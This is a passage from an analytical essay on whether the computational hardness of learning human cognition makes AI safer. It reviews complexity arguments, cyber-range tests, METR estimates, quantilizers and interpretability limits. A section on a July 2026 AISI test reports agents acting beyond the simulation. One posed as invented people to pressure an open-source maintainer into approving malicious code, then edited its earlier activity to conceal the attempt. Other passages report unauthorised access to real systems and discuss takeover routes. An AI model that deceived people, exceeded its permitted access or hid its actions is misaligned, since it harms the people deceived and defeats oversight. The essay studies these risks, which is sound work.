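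Gwern fills in the steps of a broader argument that hardness would keep any AI from having large effects. Slightly condensed, it is:

1. Most tasks an intelligent agent faces are computationally hard.
2. Any agent can solve hard tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals can.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
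5. Slightly greater rewards have only small effects in the long run.
6. So even very intelligent AIs would change little.

The examples above give reason to doubt steps 1 and 2, because much of what people need from hard problems is not hard to get. Step 3 depends on how fast the number of computing steps grows with the input size, n. If solving a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, a computer a million times faster can raise n from 100 only to about 120. If it takes 2^√n steps, the same computer can raise n from 100 to about 900. Gwern says that better hardware and code could let an agent handle inputs several times larger, which is true for problems that take 2^√n steps but not for those that take 2ⁿ.

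Even so, a small increase in size can be very valuable, which is the trouble with (4). Suppose a simple chess program considers 30 moves at each turn. Looking one turn further ahead then takes 30 times as much work, so a million-fold speed-up lets it look only about four turns further. But a player who sees four turns further than the opponent throughout a game would usually win.

Small advantages also add up, contrary to (5). Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen, whose peak chess rating was about 2882, with Komodo, an engine rated 3358 in 2016. The standard formula gives Komodo an expected score of about 94% per game. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. Carlsen and Komodo face the same hard problem, and neither has a fast method for playing perfect chess.

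Brains suggest something similar. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse, but it isn't 11 times as good at anything obvious. A human has about 113 times as many as a cat. Gwern takes this as evidence of diminishing returns, but points out that humans have remade the planet. Grace would credit much of that to human societies rather than individual brains. But AI systems can also work in groups, and whoever has trained one can run as many copies as the available computers allow.

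Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist whom Gwern quotes, seems to answer the whole argument correctly. He argues that P ≠ NP would limit human brains as well as computers. To defeat humanity, robots would "merely need to be smarter than us", which doesn't require fast methods for every NP problem. Like us, they would use rules of thumb that often fail. A shared limit is reassuring only if it keeps the stronger side's advantage small, and nothing in complexity theory implies that it does.

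Hardness could still protect people from some plans. Small errors in measuring a chaotic system grow so quickly that predicting it far ahead may be beyond any AI. A plan that depended on knowing what a parliament would do in ten years would probably fail for a similar reason. The planner could instead try to control what it can't predict. Gwern mentions John von Neumann's idea that people would predict the stable processes in the weather and control the unstable ones. Nobody controls the weather, so von Neumann's optimism is a good reason to be cautious about assuming that an AI could use this approach. Bribing or blackmailing members of a parliament is easier than controlling the weather, but it creates witnesses who could expose the plan.

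Computational hardness also affects how single-mindedly an AI could pursue a goal. An exact utility maximiser always picks the action that best serves its goal, given what it believes. Grace points out that working out that action is intractable, so anything that pursues goals in the real world can only approximate an exact maximiser. She calls such things, including people, pseudo-agents. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat, through one that also opens the windows, to a system that would fund research or build a mining empire to keep a room at the right temperature.

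The intractability of exact maximisation weakens arguments for AI risk that describe a perfect maximiser and then treat its behaviour as a prediction about real machines. But it rules out only perfect maximisation. Humans are not especially close to perfect maximisers, yet Grace thinks they are already enough like utility maximisers to be alarming. How closely AI systems approximate perfect maximisers will depend on what engineers find useful to build and on how training works, and we can infer little about either from the intractability of the exact problem.

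Fortnow's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) suggests that there are fewer practical limits than there used to be. If P = NP, we could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short formal proof. In 2022 Fortnow argued that the world was already heading towards the benefits of P = NP without losing secure cryptography. He thought then that AI was a long way from even filling in the details of his own proofs, but less than five years later AI models find the proofs themselves. They have no general method and still fail on many problems, including P versus NP. Fortnow now asks what anyone could do with P = NP that they can't already do, apart from breaking codes.

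### Codes, keys and the people who keep them

Breaking codes is the best example of a hard problem that might stop any intelligence, because users pick their keys at random, so an attacker cannot count on getting an easy case. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A superintelligent machine with no better method than guessing would take around ten trillion years to try them all, even at a billion billion guesses per second.

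An AI might find a better way to break a cipher. Nobody has proved that any widely used cipher is secure, and a proof of P ≠ NP would not be enough, because a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key, not just for some. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, reports that AI companies will soon release a major breakthrough in the theory of code-breaking, though it poses no imminent danger to systems in use. He adds that it would be "astonishing" good luck if every current protocol survived the new AI mathematicians intact. That is an informed guess, and some ciphers may well last. But their users are relying on conjectures, as people who trusted ETH were.

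An attacker also doesn't need to break the cipher. According to Gwern, Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, tapped the private cables between data centres, and got back doors into otherwise secure software. It also obtained keys by legal order and by hacking the people who held them. None of this required a breakthrough in mathematics, and Gwern considers the difficulty of factoring large numbers among the least important things that determine whether a system is secure.

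An AI could use many of the same methods, such as looking for a mistake in the program that handles the messages or persuading an employee to reveal a password. Breaking into post offices would be harder for it, and the NSA also had a large budget and legal backing.

Strong ciphers still help the defender, because an attacker who cannot break them has to obtain a key or read the message before it is encrypted, so the defender knows what to guard. A company can keep its most important keys on a device with no network connection and require two people to be present when anyone uses it. How well that works against a capable AI depends mostly on whether the device has flaws and whether the AI can fool the two people.

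## What the systems of 2025 and 2026 show about danger without human likeness

An attacker who cannot break a cipher can look for mistakes in software or deceive the people who hold the keys. Recent AI systems have looked for such mistakes and tried such deception. Meanwhile, psychologists keep finding ways AI systems behave unlike people. Few tests measure both human likeness and the ability to do harm, but together the two kinds of evidence bear on whether a machine must be humanlike to be dangerous.

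### How closely machines match people

The most ambitious recent attempt to match human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz and colleagues (2025) describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They further trained an existing language model, Meta's Llama 3.1, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each transcript gives, in plain text, the instructions, what the participant saw and what the participant chose. Given a transcript up to some point, Centaur predicts the next choice. For participants whose data the researchers had held back from training, it predicted choices better than psychologists' specialised models in almost every experiment. It also predicted choices well in some experiments whose story or structure they had changed.

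This is close to Dr. Ingenia's task, because Centaur learned from samples of situations and behaviours. Centaur also beats chance by far more than the tiny margin in the theorem, so a model can learn to predict at least some human behaviour from data. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that a laboratory task usually offers a few options in a short, simple situation, and they accept that AI-by-Learning may be solvable when situations are simple enough. Centaur also started with everything Llama had learned from a huge amount of text.

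Critics soon found situations in which Centaur does not behave like a person. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reported that it could recall strings of hundreds of digits, while most people manage about seven. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced an experiment's instructions with an order to choose one particular option. A person would follow the order, but Centaur often kept making the choices that people had made under the original instructions, apparently because it had learned patterns in the transcripts without learning what instructions are for.

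Ordinary language models have made strange mistakes too. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella and colleagues (2024) asked seven models simple questions about short texts, several times each, and gave the same questions to 400 people. The models did about as well as chance and often gave different answers to the same question. Those models are now several generations old, and current ones would very likely score much better.

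A better score would not necessarily make them more humanlike, though. Suppose a person and a program each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be wrong on only about 10 questions, while a program that copied the person would share all 100 mistakes. Researchers measure this with a number called error consistency,

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

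where two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong. With unrelated mistakes, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the person and the program share 10 mistakes, κ is 0; if they share 55, it is 0.5; and if they share all 100, it is 1. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this measure on image-recognition networks and found that the networks' mistakes overlapped with people's only slightly more than chance would predict. So a system can be about as accurate as people are without being wrong in the same places.

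### Why van Rooij and colleagues expected such failures

Van Rooij and colleagues write that the mixture of impressive performance and unhuman errors is "consistent with and predictable from" their theorem. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Engineers can only use procedures that finish in a feasible amount of time, or cut longer procedures short.
2. No procedure that finishes in a feasible amount of time solves AI-by-Learning.
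3. So every AI system that anybody has built fails to solve it.
4. So every such system makes many errors, in the sense of departing from human behaviour, and nobody can keep those errors small.

They think people overlook the errors because the field treats "better than the last system" as if it meant "accurate". A system can set a record on some dataset and still be a poor match for people in general. They also cite Schaeffer and colleagues, who argued that some abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew were products of how researchers chose to score them.

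The problem is the step from (3) to (4). Guerzhoy's objection implies that a procedure can fail on the general problem and still do well on human behaviour. Errors that humans wouldn't make don't refute this, because a learner that simply hadn't finished learning would make them too.

The prediction is also hard to test. According to van Rooij and colleagues, anyone who thinks an AI is very humanlike isn't testing it critically enough. If we accept that, a poor match with human behavior supports the theorem, while a good match is taken to show only that the test was inadequate. A fairer test would set the range of situations and the passing score beforehand. Still, they may well be right that today's systems are poor models of the mind, even if the hardness of learning isn't the reason.

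### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, measures hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an AI agent might, for example, have to find a protected piece of data. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access to download tools and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The public cannot get the models in that configuration.

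AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. It counts 19 such actions in 10 runs. The breakdown is:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs. This rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere, because most of the out-of-bounds actions were part of one sustained effort, and some agents found and reused things that earlier agents had left online.

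In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It posed as several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI thinks the deception was a by-product of trying persistently to finish a hard task. In some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution, but in others it misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly. This resembles Omohundro's argument that a system may do harmful things as steps towards an unrelated goal. Landgrebe and Smith could still say that the agent has no will of its own,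 and that only the people running the test had intentions. But those people did not intend the deception, so the agent's lack of a will did not prevent it from acting in ways nobody wanted.

AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Either way, the maintainer was a real person and the code was meant for software that people use. AISI saw only a few such events, under very specific conditions, so it could not say how likely the behaviour is outside testing.

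Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions three other incidents that summer in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Those models were also running without cyber safeguards, but they had internet access only because somebody had misconfigured an outside company's test environment.

The agent's plan to change the open-source project failed when it had to persuade a person, which fits the argument that a machine needs a good understanding of people to gain power over them. However, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent can also try many times. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts would give it about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

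### Simulated networks and real attacks

The models have since become better at the technical part. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an AISI range that simulates a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, again with safeguards off, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

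Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Twelve runs are few enough that a model with a 78% success rate would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all of them. But even a 78% success rate would be alarming for someone defending a similar network. A run succeeded if the model compromised the network, whether or not a human attacker would have done it the same way.

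People are also using AI to attack real networks. In November the British government's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attacks affected organisations in several sectors. Attackers reportedly used one AI hacking tool to compromise the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

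The NCSC also said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. The tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but for now they are easy to detect because they generate so much activity. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals much.

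The lack of novelty helps organisations that have fixed their known weaknesses, but speed and scale may be enough to cause serious harm to the rest. Suppose one organisation in 50 has left a well-known flaw open. An attacker who can check 10 organisations a week by hand will find a victim about every five weeks. With software that checks 1,000 a week, the same attacker will find about 20 victims a week without any new technique. However, the NCSC gives no figure for its "marked rise", and some of these attackers would have tried without AI. The agency took a more urgent tone after the Zero Energy result, telling all organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in AI has changed the risks they face.

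### Faster AI research

AI may also be speeding up AI development, which companies' safety policies list among the abilities to watch. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent about eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

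The main measurement behind this is a benchmark index, as Bot Mutiny explains. METR estimates that scores on the index have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, it would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's contribution. If it is really moving at 1.3 times the old pace, AI adds only about a quarter of the old pace. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

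Faster research gives people less time to prepare for the next dangerous capability, though it is not harmful in itself. An AI can help speed up research by writing code or running experiments in ways no human researcher would.

### A decoy can still cause harm

Van Rooij and colleagues would presumably call all these systems decoys, since they use that term for any AI system people build in the next few decades. If they are right, a decoy tried to trick a software maintainer, decoys broke into a well-defended simulated network, and criminals are using decoys against real organisations. The bridging premise, that an AI must be humanlike to be dangerous, is therefore false.

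If some of these systems are instead humanlike, the bridging premise could survive, but engineers would have built humanlike AI by machine learning. Defenders of the theorem might reply that it covers only learning from samples of human behaviour, and that these systems were trained partly by reward. That reply may save the theorem, but people could no longer rely on humanlike AI being out of reach.

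A sceptic could reasonably argue that these systems are dangerous because they are humanlike in certain respects. Mythos 5 could not have invented several people and written their messages without a good command of human language, which it learned largely from human text. But if partial likeness is enough to make a system dangerous, a proof that full likeness cannot be learned offers little protection, because machines already have that partial likeness.

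### Uneven abilities and the possibility of takeover

AI is still much better at some kinds of work than at others. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it could soon. METR's estimate of faster progress covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how closely scores on them reflect broader real-world abilities.

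Yet GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy 12 times out of 12. These results come from different companies' models, but they suggest that AI can be very good at something dangerous while still depending on people for other difficult work. One likely reason is that a computer can easily check whether an agent has broken into a network, so that skill is easier to train by reward than deciding which research idea is worth pursuing.

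The same unevenness is a reason to doubt that these systems could take over. A takeover would probably require a long series of steps, many of which nobody can check automatically. A plan with 20 steps, each with an independent 90% chance of success, would work only about 12% of the time if any failure ruined it. An AI that could notice and repair its failures would do better. The agent in the July test made some effort to do this when it considered carrying on under a new identity after somebody challenged its code.

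In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review covers one kind of risk from one company's models, and newer models are more capable.

The July incident does not show an ability to take over either. The agents did not try to break out of their isolated environment or attack AISI's own systems. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the first alert, although the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier, on 25 July. None of these tests measured whether an AI could keep going once people knew about it and were trying to stop it, which a takeover would require if people resisted.

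## Whether unlearnable human cognition would make AI safer or more dangerous

If van Rooij and colleagues are right, people will keep getting AI like the systems that broke into simulated networks and tried to deceive a software maintainer. Such AI would become more capable without becoming much like us, which might be worse than humanlike AI.

Suppose that the Ingenia Theorem did hold for the human distribution. Taken literally, that is hard to square with Centaur, which already beats chance in laboratory experiments. A more believable version is that no feasible method can learn to match people closely across the full range of situations they face. Someone who accepts this version could argue that it is bad news:

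1. Nobody can feasibly build humanlike AI by learning from human behaviour.
2. Companies will build very capable AI anyway, partly by training it on rewards.
3. So the very capable systems will not be humanlike.
4. People understand other minds largely by assuming that those minds resemble their own, and several proposed safety methods rely on machines learning from people.
5. So people will understand and control these systems less well than they would humanlike ones.

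Step 2 already looks true of some dangerous skills. Most of the uncertainty is about how much the losses in step 4 matter.

### Guessing what an unhumanlike mind will do

*An anthropomorphic AI dilemma*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, explains that people understand one another by finding the matching idea in their own minds. For example, a coffee cup means much the same thing to two people, so each can make sense of what the other does with it. People couldn't understand an AI this way if its abilities came from mental machinery they lack. They could still notice regularities in its behavior, but the essay argues that such rules of thumb tend to fail when a system applies its abilities to something new, as a very capable system would keep doing.

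An AI's motives could be just as unfamiliar, because it has no evolutionary history. Hot Air's *You should be terrified of superintellligent machines* (2014) points out that even a space alien would probably have evolved, and so might well care about food, injury or offspring.

AI's abilities are also unfamiliar. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) predict that AI will combine superhuman skill with errors that few humans would make. One of their examples is image classifiers, which can badly misidentify a picture after someone alters it in ways no person would notice. A classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle may still be reliable on most pictures, whereas a human who did so would seem seriously impaired. Experiments suggest that the classifier is responding consistently to features that people can't see.

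This could mislead people. Someone who sees a silly error may conclude that the system is too stupid to be dangerous, and someone who sees a brilliant exam result may trust the system with a job it can't do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject both inferences. They build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that people might be caught off guard if they expect AI to act just like us before it becomes superintelligent.

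Van Rooij and colleagues worry that people who mistake decoys for minds will misunderstand human cognition. The same mistake could be dangerous outside psychology, because people may trust a system that writes like a considerate colleague as they would trust a colleague, even if it would behave nothing like one in an unusual situation.

On the other hand, *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* argues that language models already emulate humans in many ways, and that improvements such as better memory will increase the resemblance. If so, human intuitions about them may be right fairly often. The essay on the dilemma also ends with doubts about its own argument. A mind very unlike ours might still be easy to understand, or it might be hard to understand but feasible to align, which means getting it to try to do what people want. Law and negotiation can also constrain behaviour whatever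 produces it. For example, a trader can rely on a contract without knowing how the other party thinks, if a court can enforce it.

### Imitating people

One simple safety method is to train a system to do what a person would do. A system that perfectly imitated a careful accountant would embezzle no more often than careful accountants do.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes this idea precise. The designer gives the system a reward U that leaves some things out. The true value of an action a is U(a) + I(a), where I covers everything the designer cares about but did not write down. People demonstrate the task, and their actions follow a distribution D. If the demonstrators do reasonably well on the unwritten part, so that the average of I under D is at least −k, then a system that samples its actions from D has an average true value of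 at least

E_D[U] − k.

The guarantee holds regardless of what the designer forgot to write down. Carey also proves that if I has no upper or lower limit, no other strategy has any guarantee. Every strategy that differs from D, even slightly, does infinitely badly on some unwritten concern that is consistent with the demonstrations.

An imitator that is only nearly perfect loses the formal guarantee completely. In practice, though, harm has limits, so the extra harm from a small imperfection is limited too. Suppose an imitator's distribution of choices differs from a person's by 1% and the worst possible mistake costs $1 million. The average extra cost is then at most $10,000 per decision. A company might accept that for a system that makes ten decisions a year, but not for one that makes a million. If people are unlearnable, engineers could not reliably reduce that 1% difference in every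 kind of situation, and might not know where the differences were.

### Quantilizers

A perfect imitator also can't do better than the people it copies. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a compromise in 2015 called a quantilizer. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from, say, the top 10% or 1%. On the stock market, an AI that maximised its winnings might cause a crash, while a quantilizer would pick one of the better strategies that people might actually use.

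If a quantilizer picks from the top fraction q of a base distribution D, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under D:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

If no action's harm is counted as less than zero, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% of human actions can cause at most 10 times the average harm people do, and one that picks from the top 1% at most 100 times. Suppose people do something catastrophic in one decision in a million. The top 1% quantilizer would do it in at most one decision in 10,000.

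If the base distribution is instead a learned model of people that wrongly gives the catastrophic action a probability of one in 1,000, the same formula allows a catastrophe in one decision in ten. The quantilizer theorem is still correct, but it limits harm relative to what the model would do, not what people would do.

Taylor's proposal depends on a base distribution that gives low probability to dangerous plans because people would find them bizarre. MIRI gives the example of reducing cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. Other such plans include seizing control of resources and handing the whole job to a maximiser. A model that had not learned what people find bizarre might give any of these plans too much probability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where "trusted" distributions are supposed to come from. If human behaviour is unlearnable, we cannot get them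 by training a model to imitate people.

This matters for practical versions too. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests drawing many samples from a language model that has had no reinforcement learning and choosing from the best of them, if you trust the model to predict the safe distribution. Another commenter notes that a common way of training models on human feedback already includes a penalty for moving too far from a base model. This can keep a system close to its base model, but it doesn't make the base model more human.

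Carey tested quantilizers that had only samples of human play to learn from, which is all real engineers would have. In three simulated tasks, including a pinball game, systems that maximised the written reward exploited it and did badly on the true measure. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers in all three. One quantilizer did substantially better than plain imitation in one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. So an imperfect model of human play was still useful, though the tasks were small and mistakes in them were harmless.

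Losing quantilizers might not matter much anyway. MIRI reports that Taylor found ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that limiting optimisation in this way would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, and a comment on the research group Forethought's newsletter says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Quantilizers are also poorly suited to tasks that people almost never accomplish. If only one human attempt in a billion would cure a disease, a quantilizer has to pick from roughly the top billionth of actions to have a good chance of curing it, which raises the limit on harm to a billion times the human level.

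### Inferring what people want

Instead of copying people, an AI could watch them, work out what they value, and pursue that. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that an observer cannot work out what somebody values from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. The observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R), and many different pairs of p and R produce the same π.

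Suppose someone loses a game of chess. An observer could explain every move in any of these ways:

- The player wanted to win and played badly.
- The player wanted to lose and was bad at trying to lose.
- The player wanted to make exactly those moves and did so perfectly.
- The player wanted nothing and makes those moves whatever the goal.

More observations do not help, because the same explanations fit everything the person ever does. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. The last two explanations are about as simple as any can be, since they add almost nothing to a description of the behaviour. The second is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses the sign of both the goal and the planner. An AI that chose the wrong explanation could work against the person it was meant to help.

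Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour perfectly. Under the Ingenia Theorem, the observer could not have even that knowledge. But a proof that people are unlearnable would rule out less than it seems to, because even perfect knowledge of people's behaviour is not enough to infer their preferences. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, classify this limit as a problem of indistinguishability, not intractability. A faster computer might help with an intractable problem, but it can't help choose between explanations that fit the data equally well.

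People infer what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they did not get these assumptions from observation alone. A humanlike AI would presumably share them too. If the argument against humanlike AI is right, somebody would have to build these assumptions into AI instead, which is a real disadvantage.

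Still, an AI may be able to learn a lot about people's values without predicting their behavior closely. For example, nearly everyone wants to avoid being hit by a car, and one can know this without being able to guess what they will say at dinner.

### When the safety work is computationally hard

Safety researchers also want to look inside a system, since its behaviour may mislead them. One approach is to find its circuits, small groups of artificial neurons that produce a particular behaviour. Federico Adolfi, who co-wrote the 2024 paper containing the Ingenia Theorem, has studied how hard this is. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued that explaining a cognitive system through its neural circuitry would remain hard even if many practical obstacles disappeared. *Complexity-theoretic limits on ANN reverse-engineering* (2024)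 extended this kind of result to artificial networks and listed user safety among the hoped-for benefits of reverse-engineering them.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) give the fullest treatment in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They show that it is NP-hard to find a circuit, within a given size limit, that by itself produces a network's output on a given input. The problem stays hard, in a related technical sense, when the network has few layers, and even approximating the smallest such circuit is hard. They place the problem of finding a circuit that works on every possible input in a class that theorists believe is harder still.

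In an easier version of the problem, the goal is to find any circuit that reproduces the behaviour and identify one neuron in it whose removal would break that behaviour. A researcher can remove neurons one at a time until the behaviour breaks. The solution is the circuit just before the break, together with the neuron whose removal caused it. In a network of 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 tests, even though there are about 10³⁰ possible groups of neurons. However, the circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful.

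The caution about worst-case results applies here too, because engineers do not train arbitrary networks. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that makes them easier to analyse, though they think the evidence so far is against this. They also write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that needs computation roughly proportional to the square of the number of places it examines in the model. This is consistent with the hardness results, because finding a plausible circuit is easier than finding the smallest one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents work on automated methods with provable guarantees.

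These results apply to both humanlike and unhumanlike networks, so they do not follow from the Ingenia Theorem. But anyone reassured by how hard dangerous AI is to build should also consider how hard it is to inspect.

Worst cases may matter more for safety than for building AI. A company can sell a system that works only on easy cases, but showing that the system will never help with a poison attack requires considering every possible request, including the hard ones, where it may fail. Safety researchers can respond by choosing designs that are easier to check or by accepting weaker assurances.

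Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, analyses alignment itself as a problem of reaching agreement. Alice, a human, and Rob, a robot, exchange messages about how good they expect the outcome of a task to be. They succeed if their estimates end up within ε of each other with probability above 1 − δ. If the task has S possible states, Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most proportional to

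S + 1/(ε²δ²).

When a state takes 100 bits to describe, S is about 10³⁰. But Scott Aaronson had earlier shown that if Alice and Rob start with the same beliefs, about 1/(δε²) messages are enough, regardless of the number of states. With ε and δ both at 0.1, that is about 1,000 messages, ignoring a constant factor.

This contrast supports the bad-news argument more directly than the interpretability results do, because it shows how useful it could be for a machine to start with the same beliefs as people. But 10³⁰ is an upper limit that has to hold even for very different starting beliefs, and a Rob trained on human text would probably start much closer to Alice. Nayebi proves that some slowdown is unavoidable when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large, but also describes conditions under which alignment is more feasible. Safety also may not require full agreement. A robot that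 stops when Alice tells it to could be fairly safe even if the two disagree about a lot.

### Why the result might still be reassuring

To carry out a long plan against people who resist it, an AI would need much of the flexibility that van Rooij and colleagues consider out of reach. Without it, an AI might be excellent at breaking into networks and still get stuck when somebody unplugs a server or asks to meet in person. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that the attributes that make an agent generally intelligent also make it capable of dangerous behaviour. A system without those attributes would lack at least one source of danger, though it could still be unsafe.

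Unlearnability might also prevent one kind of sudden jump in AI capability. *An anthropomorphic AI dilemma* describes a danger specific to humanlike AI, that engineers could scale it up quickly. They might let it hold many more ideas in mind at once, or copy one mind's best habits of thought into ten thousand others. They can't do this if nobody can build a humanlike AI, although unhumanlike systems might improve quickly in other ways.

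Gaps in an AI system's abilities would make it easier to contain if people knew what the gaps were and the gaps persisted. For example, if a bank's AI could not arrange an in-person meeting, the bank could require in-person approval for large transfers. The bank would have to keep checking for this gap, because a later version might arrange the meeting by hiring someone.

Some safety methods would also still work if human cognition could not be learned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training that ignores outcomes beyond a limited time, which gives the system less incentive to learn elaborate strategies. It reports that Farquhar and colleagues combined this with an overseer's approval of individual actions, and that language-model agents trained this way can avoid cheating that takes several steps to set up. This method doesn't require the agent to think like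 a human, but the overseer must be able to tell whether each step is a good idea.

The reassuring argument is most convincing for AI takeover, which probably requires long plans. The argument that unhumanlike AI is worse seems stronger for accidents, since people may give a strange system jobs it will fail at in ways they don't expect. Neither argument makes much difference to the risk from criminals who already have a tool that works.

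### An illustrative calculation

Let p be somebody's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe if the theorem does not apply to human behaviour. Let s be the share of that risk that requires humanlike AI, and q the person's credence that the theorem does apply and rules such AI out. With probability q the risk falls to p(1 − s), and otherwise it stays at p. The new estimate is

q × p(1 − s) + (1 − q) × p = p(1 − sq).

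If p is 10%, the results are as follows. The inputs are invented, and only the comparison between them matters.

| Share of risk that requires humanlike AI | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.2 | 9% | 8.2% | 8% |
| s = 0.9 | 5.5% | 1.9% | 1% |

In the formula, s and q have the same effect, but a better proof can raise only q. Someone who thinks s is 0.2 and becomes certain of the theorem should lower their risk estimate only from 10% to 8%. To get from 10% to 1.9%, a person needs to believe that nearly all the danger comes from humanlike systems, which is close to the bridging premise. The dispute is therefore mainly about s, and the theorem provides no evidence about it. Misuse and accidents mostly do not require humanlike AI, so a high s would have to come from takeover scenarios, and even those may require only human-level ability rather than humanlike cognition.

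The formula also leaves out any risk that unhumanlike systems would add, for example because people misread them or because safety methods that rely on learning from humans stop working. If this extra risk is r percentage points when the theorem applies, the estimate becomes p(1 − sq) + qr, and the theorem raises it whenever r is greater than ps. With p = 10% and s = 0.2, r would only have to exceed 2 points, so the remaining 8% would have to grow by more than a quarter. With s = 0.9, r would have to exceed 9 points, so the remaining 1% would have to grow more than tenfold.
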